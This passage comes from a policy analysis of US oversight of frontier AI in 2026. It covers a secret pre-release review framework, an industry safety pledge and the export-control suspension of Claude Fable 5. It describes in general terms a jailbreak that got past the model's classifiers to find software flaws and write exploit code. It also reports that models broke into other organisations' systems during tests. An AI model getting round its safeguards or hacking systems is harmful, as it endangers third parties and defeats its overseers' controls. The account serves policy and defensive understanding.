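What outsiders know comes mostly from people who were briefed. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, gathered these accounts two days after the meeting:

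- The framework covers closed models, the kind whose weights the developer keeps, if they are state of the art and present a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition.
- Developers can submit a model for up to 30 days before release, in a form as close as possible to the one they intend to launch.
- Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the review, with no single agency in charge.
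- During the review the model stays in a high-security environment that logs access in detail, and the company limits its own employees' use of it.

The second of these is reasonable, because a test of an early version may reveal little about the product people will use. But a developer that submits a nearly finished model has little time left to change it, and has probably been using earlier versions internally for months. The limit on employees' access would reduce internal use, but only during the review. If the reports are accurate, this is a rare case of a government restricting a company's internal use of its own model. Even the laws in California and New York do not restrict that.

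Leaving out open-weight models is harder to defend, since nobody can recall them after release. The US government can't make Chinese developers submit their models, which may explain the choice, but the exclusion seems to apply to American open models too. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights were unsure whether they could submit a model.

Officials have good reasons to classify the benchmark, but it is much less clear what they protect by keeping the definitions, deadlines and rules for choosing partners secret. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that wants enforceable rules for AI, objected: "If only tech companies know what's in the rulebook, it doesn't work." The Center for American Progress gives a hypothetical example in which the administration names the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election and leaves out its Democratic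 counterpart. The public would have no way of finding out if this happened. Several senators have written to the administration to ask for information.

OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September, after the framework was final. Brockman said the government had looked at the model and requested no changes, but it is unclear how long officials had the model, which tests they ran and whether OpenAI could have launched it over their objections. It is also unclear whether Google's Gemini 4 went through a similar review.

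### The Joint Commitment and the Super Intelligence Force

Through the summer, companies kept disclosing that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests. The administration responded with a one-page pledge, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September, when the heads of the leading AI companies met Trump at the White House. Trump published it as the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". He prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and ordered the federal government to adopt it the same day.

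The signers promised four layers of controls and auditing, and Duball describes the main terms in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) and give the responsible staff enough authority to stop models from hacking other systems. Outside evaluators are to assess the company, and an independent committee of its board is to review reports on how well the controls work.

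These are sensible things to ask of a company, and most apply while it is still developing a model, which is when the summer's incidents happened. But the reported terms don't require a company to delay a release if an evaluator finds something alarming, and the White House announced no way to enforce them. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". He argued that such complex models are very hard for outsiders to examine, although his June order had asked the NSA to organise such examinations.

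People at the meeting disagreed about what the pact meant. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were accepting responsibility for safety. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta agreed with Amodei that more would follow. The text mentions future "laws or regulations", so it at least allows for them. Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) welcomed the pact as a path towards self-regulation but found that it left other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

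On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Its stated task is to keep America ahead in AI while protecting Americans' interests (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). It also deals with consumers, public-interest groups, technology companies and the operators of critical infrastructure (The News International, *'Super Intelligence Force'*, 2026).

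Two months later, the Force took its most concrete known step by giving frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Setting a date is progress on the Joint Commitment's promise of outside evaluation, though a company can meet the deadline without completing an audit. An auditor hired by the developer may also have the divided loyalties that Brundage and colleagues described. It's not clear what will happen to a company that misses the deadline.

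### Is this licensing in all but name?

The administration presents the reviews as voluntary. The order disclaims licensing, OpenAI said it delayed GPT-5.6 in response to a request, and the companies agreed to the August framework. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that Vance, at the September meeting, praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress and takes no side, also describes the arrangement as voluntary oversight that stops short of formal licensing. It warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short to find the risks.

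Critics on the left and right think the word "voluntary" is misleading. The Center for American Progress argues that no single step created a licensing system but that the steps together amount to one. The government sets the standards, decides who gets early access and influences when the public may use a model, and companies tempted to refuse know what happened to Anthropic. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, calls it a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" and expects it to be more burdensome than Biden's policy. These critics want very different AI policies, so their agreement is some evidence for their view, even though both have reasons to attack this policy. Law firms, which have less reason to exaggerate, are more cautious. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but stresses how extensive a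 system it creates for reviewing models before release.

Settling the disagreement requires knowing what would happen to a developer that refused to comply. A licensing law would specify the consequences, but nobody outside the government knows what they would be under the American arrangement, because no leading developer is known to have launched a model after officials asked it to wait. The Anthropic case is the best evidence that refusing would harm a developer, but it is imperfect because the government acted there against models that were already available. The Center for American Progress itself accepts that the action may have been legitimate, and that another administration might have done the same.

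On balance, the critics are closer to the truth about the largest developers of closed models. A company with government contracts to lose and a recent example of export controls in mind would be reckless to treat a request to wait as optional. For those companies, the arrangement probably works as a permission requirement whenever officials choose to use it. It does not work that way for open-weight models. Officials also might not ask about a model that ought to worry them, whereas under a true licence the developer has to wait even if no official has noticed a problem.

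The arrangement also lacks most of what makes licensing tolerable to companies. An applicant for an aircraft certificate can read the requirements, learn why the regulator refused and challenge the decision. OpenAI had no published standard to meet in June, and a smaller company that was not included in the August discussions may not know whether the framework applies to it. Representative Lori Trahan argues that oversight of AI belongs in a civilian agency, where people can see and question it. Oversight has instead moved further into the intelligence agencies. The NSA's director designates models, and the director of national intelligence leads the Force.

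Trahan's FRONTIER Act is one of three bills in Congress that would replace informal requests with legal powers. Hashim and colleagues explain that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the most like drug approval, because developers would need the regulator's approval to release any advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the administration already does. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

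The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft and the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties. It would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before they are deployed, whether internally or externally. CAISI could also limit how fast a developer's models gain new capabilities. The Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after the bill became law. If Congress passed it in January 2027, those measures would start in July 2028.

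## What happened when the United States stopped Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used existing export law to stop two frontier models. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, described this as the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. It is also the fullest example so far of a government stopping a model, examining the evidence and letting it return.

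### The launch

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Anyone could use Fable 5, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the unrestricted model could find and exploit software weaknesses better than all but the most skilled human experts, so the safeguards in the public version mattered a great deal.

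Anthropic had trained Fable 5 to decline dangerous requests. It also used classifiers, smaller AI systems that check a conversation and block the answer if something looks harmful. Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, so that an attacker who got slightly past them would still not reach anything dangerous. Anthropic calls this a safety margin.

Before the launch, the US government, UK AISI, private firms and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking these safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Nobody found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of cyber abilities. Anthropic had warned that people would probably find narrower ones.

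It is unclear whether the government had agreed to the release. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), a source close to Anthropic said the company had given several notices of the launch and heard no objection. Two days later, in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), Anthropic claimed it had received explicit approval. An official who stays silent hasn't promised anything, and no published document appears to show which account is correct.

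### The report from Amazon

Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, tested Fable 5 in its first days. Its researchers found a way to make the model identify several software flaws, although the classifiers should have prevented it from doing so. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

Amazon promptly told Anthropic about the problem, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also mentioned it to White House officials during a call about something else, and they encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. A source in Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) said instead that the administration had asked Amazon for feedback. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios.

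Some of these officials already distrusted Anthropic. They had approved 111 organisations, many overseas, to receive the earlier Mythos model, and Anthropic then told them it had added about 50 more. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. Anthropic cut off the company's access when asked, but Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

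### What officials say happened on 12 June

On Friday morning Bessent met Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, and other senior officials. Officials then held three calls with Dario Amodei. According to Politico, they had checked Amazon's findings with the NSA and felt they had "proof". They urged Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily and work with them on the weakness. Amodei argued that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information, but did not commit to withdrawing the model. Bessent told him this was a "bad decision".

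Officials were angry about Anthropic's response. A senior White House official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us". A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic at first refused to act and dismissed the jailbreak as "not a real issue". A senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026). Other officials said they had told Anthropic that this launch would be the first test of the June executive order.

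David Sacks gave the most detailed public account. He wrote that a trusted partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that the administration had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Sacks said Anthropic had put a consumer product ahead of safety, which it had always called its top priority.

People close to Anthropic dispute much of this. They say the government called at about 1 pm and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, without sharing any details of the threat. They also say Anthropic never refused to fix anything.

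Both accounts could be partly true. The 90 minutes would have run out at about 2.30 pm, but Lutnick's letter didn't arrive until 5.21 pm, so officials could have pleaded with the company in the nearly three hours after their deadline passed. Neither side claims that Amodei agreed to take Fable 5 offline, but it is much less certain whether he refused to repair it. The officials who described the calls were anonymous, and Sacks said his version was what he believed after talking to people inside and outside government, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*.

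The fullest explanation from a named official came in July, when Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export control bureau, testified to a House committee. He said of the decision, "It wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks of spreading the model, and that this kind of assessment was CAISI's job, but he did not describe the findings. The State, Defense and Energy departments had not formally reviewed the decision, and Kessler said the law did not require them to.

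### Why Anthropic shut the models down for everyone

Lutnick's letter barred Anthropic from giving either model to a foreign national without a licence. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone by about 10 pm.

That was roughly nine hours after the government's first call, which is quick for a product that Anthropic says had reached hundreds of millions of people. The speed supports the argument that a government can act after release when the developer hosts the model. But officials acted because Amazon had warned them. Government testers had examined Fable 5 before the launch, and the administration had raised no known objection.

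The shutdown also affected users who had no part in the dispute. Nolan (2026) reports in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that the British MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5. The model had been available for only three days, so few of them can have come to depend on it.

### How serious was the jailbreak?

Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing Amazon's report with the government and Amazon. It found that several less capable models, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. All eight models it named, including the small and relatively weak Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit for the single flaw in question. Anthropic described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws.

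Katie Moussouris, who runs the cybersecurity company Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with its contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask and that every AI model needs to be able to answer. Anthropic had given her the report, so she was not a wholly independent judge.

The comparison is good evidence that Amazon's examples gave attackers nothing new. It is weaker evidence about what the technique could have done, because the flaws were simple and Fable 5 didn't need its unusual abilities to find them. A much harder target would have been a better test. Officials told Fox Business that the workaround gave access to the model's full cyber abilities, which would be far more serious, but they have published no evidence for this.

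### How the models came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic went to Washington that weekend and met CAISI's researchers on Monday 15 June. The talks ended without a deal. Officials still believed users could access Mythos's abilities through Fable 5, as Wired reported in *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026).

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Anthropic's foreign employees could also use it again. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at any time, and the controls on Fable 5 stayed in place (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026).

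The version with fewer safeguards came back first. This makes sense if officials trusted a short list of customers more than they trusted classifiers, but Anthropic's partners abroad were still waiting for access at the end of the month.

For Fable 5, Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the behaviour in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases, and that the remaining answers may contain information too vague to help an attacker. The figure covers only that technique, and attackers can try more than once. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, someone who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. The true risk is probably lower, because real attempts aren't independent and Anthropic also looks for patterns of misuse.

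The new classifier blocks more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. When this happens, users see a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic did not say how many requests this affects, which makes the 99% figure hard to judge, since a classifier could block every attack by blocking everything. Some harmless requests were bound to be blocked, because an attacker looking for a flaw and a programmer trying to fix one may type the same words.

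CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says CAISI's researchers agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but Anthropic is the only source for that verdict. If Anthropic's summary is accurate, testers in Lutnick's own department thought highly of the safeguards that he had treated as inadequate.

Lutnick lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

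### What Anthropic undertook

When it announced the return, Anthropic made four commitments, some of which built on work it was already doing with the government:

- **Early access.** Government testers will get models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, before broad release. Anthropic's staff will help with the testing.
- **Information sharing.** Anthropic will investigate significant jailbreaks quickly, tell the government about them and provide the new safeguards for testing. It will also share its reports on threats before publishing them.
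- **Joint research.** Anthropic will set up teams to work on the government's priorities and supply a significant amount of computing power.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic will work with the government and other developers towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

None of these commits Anthropic to hold back a model if the testers object. The private terms may have gone further, because Lutnick's letter of 26 June also mentioned an unexplained commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Anthropic had strong reasons to settle. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) points out that the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors would worry about a government that could switch off its best products.

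### A scale for jailbreaks

Much of the argument on 12 June was about how bad this jailbreak was, and the two sides had no agreed way to measure it. Anthropic has since proposed a four-part scale, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The right-hand column applies the scale to Amazon's technique, using both sides' public statements.

| Criterion | What it measures | Amazon's technique |
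|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools | Low, if Anthropic's comparison is right |
| Breadth | How many different offensive tasks it works for | Disputed |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort it takes to turn into an attack | Easy to prompt; the rest is unclear |
| Discoverability | How easily someone could obtain the technique | Probably high, since it resembles an ordinary request |

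A technique can therefore score low on what it gives an attacker and high on how fast it could spread. Anthropic's proposal of 30 June had no rule for combining the scores, so the two sides could have given the same scores on 12 June and still disagreed. The first criterion also reflects Anthropic's view that a jailbreak matters less if other models can do the same thing.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary defences as soon as it confirms the severity, but it does not promise to withdraw the model.

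### Political pressure or a proper use of power?

Kahn's (2026) *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* reported that Dean Ball, who worked briefly on AI policy in the Trump administration, couldn't tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery". There were grounds to suspect lawfare, since Anthropic was already in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon and Sacks had accused it of fearmongering to win favourable regulation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* noted that it was unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, worried that the order would make developers less open with officials in future.

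Sacks denied any link with the Pentagon dispute and argued that a way to operate a cyberweapon is serious almost by definition. Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by advertising how dangerous its model was. He wrote that a government will eventually believe a company that keeps describing its product as a munition.

The order was probably not just political punishment. A company with billions of dollars invested in Anthropic raised the alarm, and the government backed down within three weeks, once it had a technical fix. Bad relations may better explain why officials acted so bluntly. Sources told Axios that personality clashes contributed to the hasty use of such a crude tool.

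### How much proof did officials need?

Six days after the order, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what threshold of evidence he had applied. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether the department had tested other models against the same standard and what would persuade it to lift the controls. The administration has not published a standard, so outsiders have to infer one from what officials did.

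U.S. officials stopped Fable 5 after seeing one way past the safeguards of a model they already considered dangerous. An official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set. On that view, it hardly matters that GPT-5.5 could find the same flaws, because its safeguards were not holding back comparably dangerous abilities. Anthropic wanted evidence that the jailbreak had given someone a dangerous ability, but officials thought the failure of the safeguards was enough.

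The officials' standard would be impossible to apply consistently. Under it, no model as capable as Mythos could be released to the public if Anthropic is right that every safeguard in the industry has some narrow bypass. Officials did not follow the standard on 30 June, when they let Fable 5 return with one known gap mostly closed and no proof that there weren't others.

A short suspension while experts check the model can still reasonably require less evidence than a permanent refusal. But the developer needs to know what would end the suspension, and officials gave different answers. Sacks said the model could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. The day before, in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), an administration official had said it must stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, perhaps in a few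 weeks, which Anthropic could not control. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, cites a person familiar with the matter for a third concern, that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this during the talks, and a better classifier on Fable 5 would not have solved it.

Kessler told Congress in July that the restrictions were a step towards objective standards for the whole government, according to *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards* (Swift, 2026). When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread.

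## Can the United States government lawfully refuse a release?

Congress has never required developers to get federal permission before releasing an AI model. An official who wants to stop a release has to rely on powers over exports, foreign property, defence production or government purchasing. Export law came closest to working as a licensing requirement in June 2026, but its use against Fable 5 was legally doubtful, and no court appears to have ruled on it.

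### Export control law

Early accounts disagreed about which law Lutnick had used, partly because they appeared before outsiders could read the letter. Just Security, for example, pointed to a power over exports that might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, according to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, and it cites different provisions. A law firm's analysis, Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), identifies two:

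- 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
- 15 C.F.R. § 744.22(b), part of the department's export regulations, lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia.

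Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that imposes a licence requirement on one company immediately and without public consultation. Commerce has sent these letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) mentions some sent to Nvidia in 2025. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls*, Anthropic could have applied for a licence through the department's usual website, and it faced criminal and civil penalties if it ignored the letter.

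This kind of letter was an ordinary tool, but Commerce had never used one on an AI model. A licence is required only for an export, and it isn't obvious that Anthropic exports anything when someone in Toronto types a question and a computer in the United States sends back an answer. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) distinguishes three things the government might be trying to control.

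The law applies most clearly to the model's weights, since they are the technology itself. But customers of a hosted model never receive the weights, so a control on weights alone would mainly affect Anthropic's foreign employees, including some of the people who would have to repair the safeguards.

The model's answers might also count as "technology", which the regulations define to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item. Working code for a cyberattack could meet that definition. However, the letter covers the models rather than particular answers, and Mayer Brown points out that the letter doesn't name any controlled item that the models are needed to produce or use.

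The government's broadest claim, that access to the model is itself an export, is probably also its weakest. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the export control bureau advised companies that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and the advice is still on its website. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend the law to remote access. This suggests that House members thought the existing law didn't cover it.

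The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can train its own model on Fable 5's answers, a practice called distillation, so access to the model gradually gives away the technology. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. The Harvard Law Review essay counters this argument by comparing the model to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code, the version that programmers write, can count as an export, but giving them the version that computers run does not, even though an engineer can, with effort, work back from it to something like the source code.

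Another problem is that the letter covered every foreign national, including those from allied countries, while the regulation is about military intelligence in a few countries. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give some basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds "without precedent". Under the 2018 Act, officials are also supposed to identify emerging technologies through a process that includes other departments and public comment. Lutnick's letter followed no formal review of that kind.

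### Why a court may never decide

A company that objects to a federal decision normally sues under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges overturn arbitrary decisions. Congress exempted export controls from most of that law. A challenger must therefore show that the Commerce Department exceeded its powers altogether or violated the Constitution, which is much harder than showing that it acted arbitrarily.

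Legion LegalTech, an American company with developers in Canada, sued the US government on 23 June after losing access to Fable 5. It argued that Lutnick's letter went beyond what the export statute and other laws allow, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the government can argue that there is nothing left to decide. Legion could reply that the controls might return, because Commerce reserved the right to reconsider if circumstances change or if Anthropic should "fail to adhere to its commitments", according to Lutnick's letter of 30 June, quoted in Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

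Anthropic did not sue over the export controls, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies might also do better to negotiate. The suspension lasted 18 days, whereas Anthropic's challenge to its Pentagon blacklisting took about six months to reach an appeals court decision. A legally weak order can still be effective, because a developer whose best product is offline will usually accept conditions before it could win a lawsuit.

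Rozenshtein, writing before the letter was public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". Based on the letter's published text, the government would probably win a case limited to model weights. It would probably lose one about ordinary use of a hosted model, unless the judges deferred heavily to its national security claims.

Even a clear victory would not give the government the power to refuse releases to Americans, because the letter did not apply to US citizens or permanent residents. They lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users they were. HSF Kramer reports that the company has since updated its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. A developer that can check nationality could keep serving Americans after a similar letter.

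Export controls might not apply to open weights at all, because the regulations generally don't cover software that is already freely available to the public. Reddie (2026) notes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that open-weight models have so far avoided export restrictions. Mayer Brown suggests that Commerce could replace private letters with a published rule covering every model above a stated technical threshold. Such a rule would be fairer to developers, but it would still regulate only exports, not domestic releases.

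### Emergency powers and defence production

Under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA), a president who has declared an emergency over a foreign threat can block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. Most American sanctions are based on it. IEEPA may fit remote access better than export law does, since the sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services.

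But IEEPA, unlike export law, has an exception called the Berman Amendment, which bars a president from using IEEPA to restrict "informational materials", such as books, films and news. Two federal judges relied partly on that exception in 2020 when they blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok. A model's answers are arguably informational materials too, although a court might treat working attack code differently. IEEPA also gives the president no general power over sales by American companies to American customers.

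The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government put its orders ahead of other customers', direct scarce supplies and collect information from industry. Biden's reporting rule for frontier developers relied on it. In February 2026, Pentagon officials threatened to use the act to make Anthropic supply its technology on the military's terms, according to Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026). That would have forced a company to provide a model rather than withhold it. In theory, officials could delay a launch by claiming so much of a developer's computing power that little remained for the public, but a court would probably ask whether the military needed that much.

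### Refusing to buy

The government has much more freedom as a customer. Anthropic's contracts did not allow the Pentagon to use Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. When the company refused to drop these terms, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared it a supply chain risk, and Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products.

Anthropic challenged two parallel designations, with conflicting results so far. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) says of the government's evidence, "The record is slim." Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reports that Judge Rita Lin ruled the designation before her unlawful and found that the government had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights. A month later, on 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal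 appeals court in Washington, upheld the other designation by two votes to one under a different statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a security risk in its systems, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

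Procurement law can't stop a public release, whoever wins in court. *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"* reports that government lawyers in the California case accepted that Pentagon contractors could still use Claude for other work. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public three months after Hegseth's decision.

### Why an executive order isn't enough

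A president can tell federal agencies what to do, but can impose duties on a private company only with authority from a statute or the Constitution. The Supreme Court applied this principle in 1952, after President Truman seized steel mills to keep them running during the Korean War. It held that he needed authority from Congress, even in wartime.

Trump's June order therefore could not have created a licence requirement by itself, even if it had not expressly disclaimed one. Arnold & Porter's *New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight* (2026) observes that the order does not specify what happens to developers that don't take part, which leaves agencies room to create incentives. For example, an agency could favour cooperative companies when it awards contracts, but it would need legal authority for that too.

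The Supreme Court has also become less willing to find broad new powers in old statutes. Under its major questions doctrine, an agency that claims a power of vast economic or political significance must point to clear authority from Congress. The Court used the doctrine in 2022 to limit the Environmental Protection Agency's power over carbon emissions from power stations. In February 2026 it held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not authorise tariffs, though only three justices relied on the doctrine.

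A developer could argue that control over who may use frontier AI is plainly a major question under the major questions doctrine. Commerce had never claimed this power before, its own published advice suggested it didn't have it, and Congress was considering a bill to grant part of it. The government would answer that Congress wrote the 2018 Act to deal with technologies it couldn't foresee, and that Lutnick restricted only two models. Justice Brett Kavanaugh has argued that the doctrine does not normally apply to national security or foreign policy. The developer's argument would be much stronger against a permanent licensing system built on "is informed" letters than against a short suspension of one model.

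### Is a model a form of speech?

Even if Congress clearly authorized the government to refuse a release, a refusal could still violate the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, where the government stops someone from publishing instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. An approval rule for AI would be a prior restraint if releasing a model counts as speech.

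The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon and required a licence to export it. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. In 1999 an appeals court panel ruled for him two to one. It held that programmers use source code to share ideas, and that the licensing rules gave officials too much discretion, with no firm deadline or proper court review. The panel's opinion lost its force when the full court agreed to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. In 2000 another appeals court agreed that source code is protected speech, but said that national security might still justify restrictions.

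A developer that wants to publish weights could argue that they are also a file that researchers study, alter and share. But nobody can read billions of numbers the way a programmer reads source code. The panel in Bernstein's case stressed that people could read his code, and expressly did not rule on the version that only computers use. Weights resemble that second version more closely. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did, not at any idea it expressed.

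A model's answers look more like speech, since they are mostly words and people have a right to receive information, but the law is unsettled. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to hold, at that stage of a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, that a chatbot's output was speech.

Much would depend on why the government refused a release. In 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law that required TikTok to cut its ties with its Chinese owner or close in the United States. The Court used a less demanding test because the law was about national security and not the content of videos. A refusal based on a model's ability to break into computers could pass the same test, but one based on the political slant of its answers almost certainly could not. The Center for American Progress worries that officials could secretly demand changes to that slant as a condition of release, and under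 an unpublished framework it would be hard to prove that they hadn't.

Motive also mattered in the Pentagon case. Judge Lin wrote that "the empty invocation of national security is not a blank check" for punishment and retaliation. Anthropic could have made a similar argument about the export controls, especially since Hegseth publicly celebrated them, but it would have had to overcome evidence that officials were responding to a real report from Amazon.

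### The right to an answer

The Constitution also requires due process, which usually means notice and a chance to respond before the government takes away something valuable. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit applied that requirement to a national security decision. A Chinese-owned company had bought wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, and President Obama ordered it to sell them. The court held that the company had a right to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it.

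Anthropic says it got 90 minutes and no details of the threat. In an emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing later, as it does when it seizes contaminated food, and a model that helps attackers would be a strong case for doing so. But that justification weakens with each week that passes. Spencer Fane found that the letter ending the suspension did not provide for notice, a hearing or an appeal, and set no criteria for imposing controls again. The R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that using export law this way, without published criteria, discredits that law. A Cato Institute commentary says hardly anyone in the industry had expected such an order, so companies could not have planned for it.

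These are mainly arguments about procedure, and a well-written law could meet most of them. In 1965 the Supreme Court allowed cities and states to license films if the censor decided quickly, went to court to justify a refusal and bore the burden of proof. An approval rule for hosted models would probably survive a court challenge if it included a published standard, a short deadline and quick access to a judge. A permanent ban on publishing weights would be more likely to be struck down, because it restricts publication itself.

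### What the bills would let an official refuse

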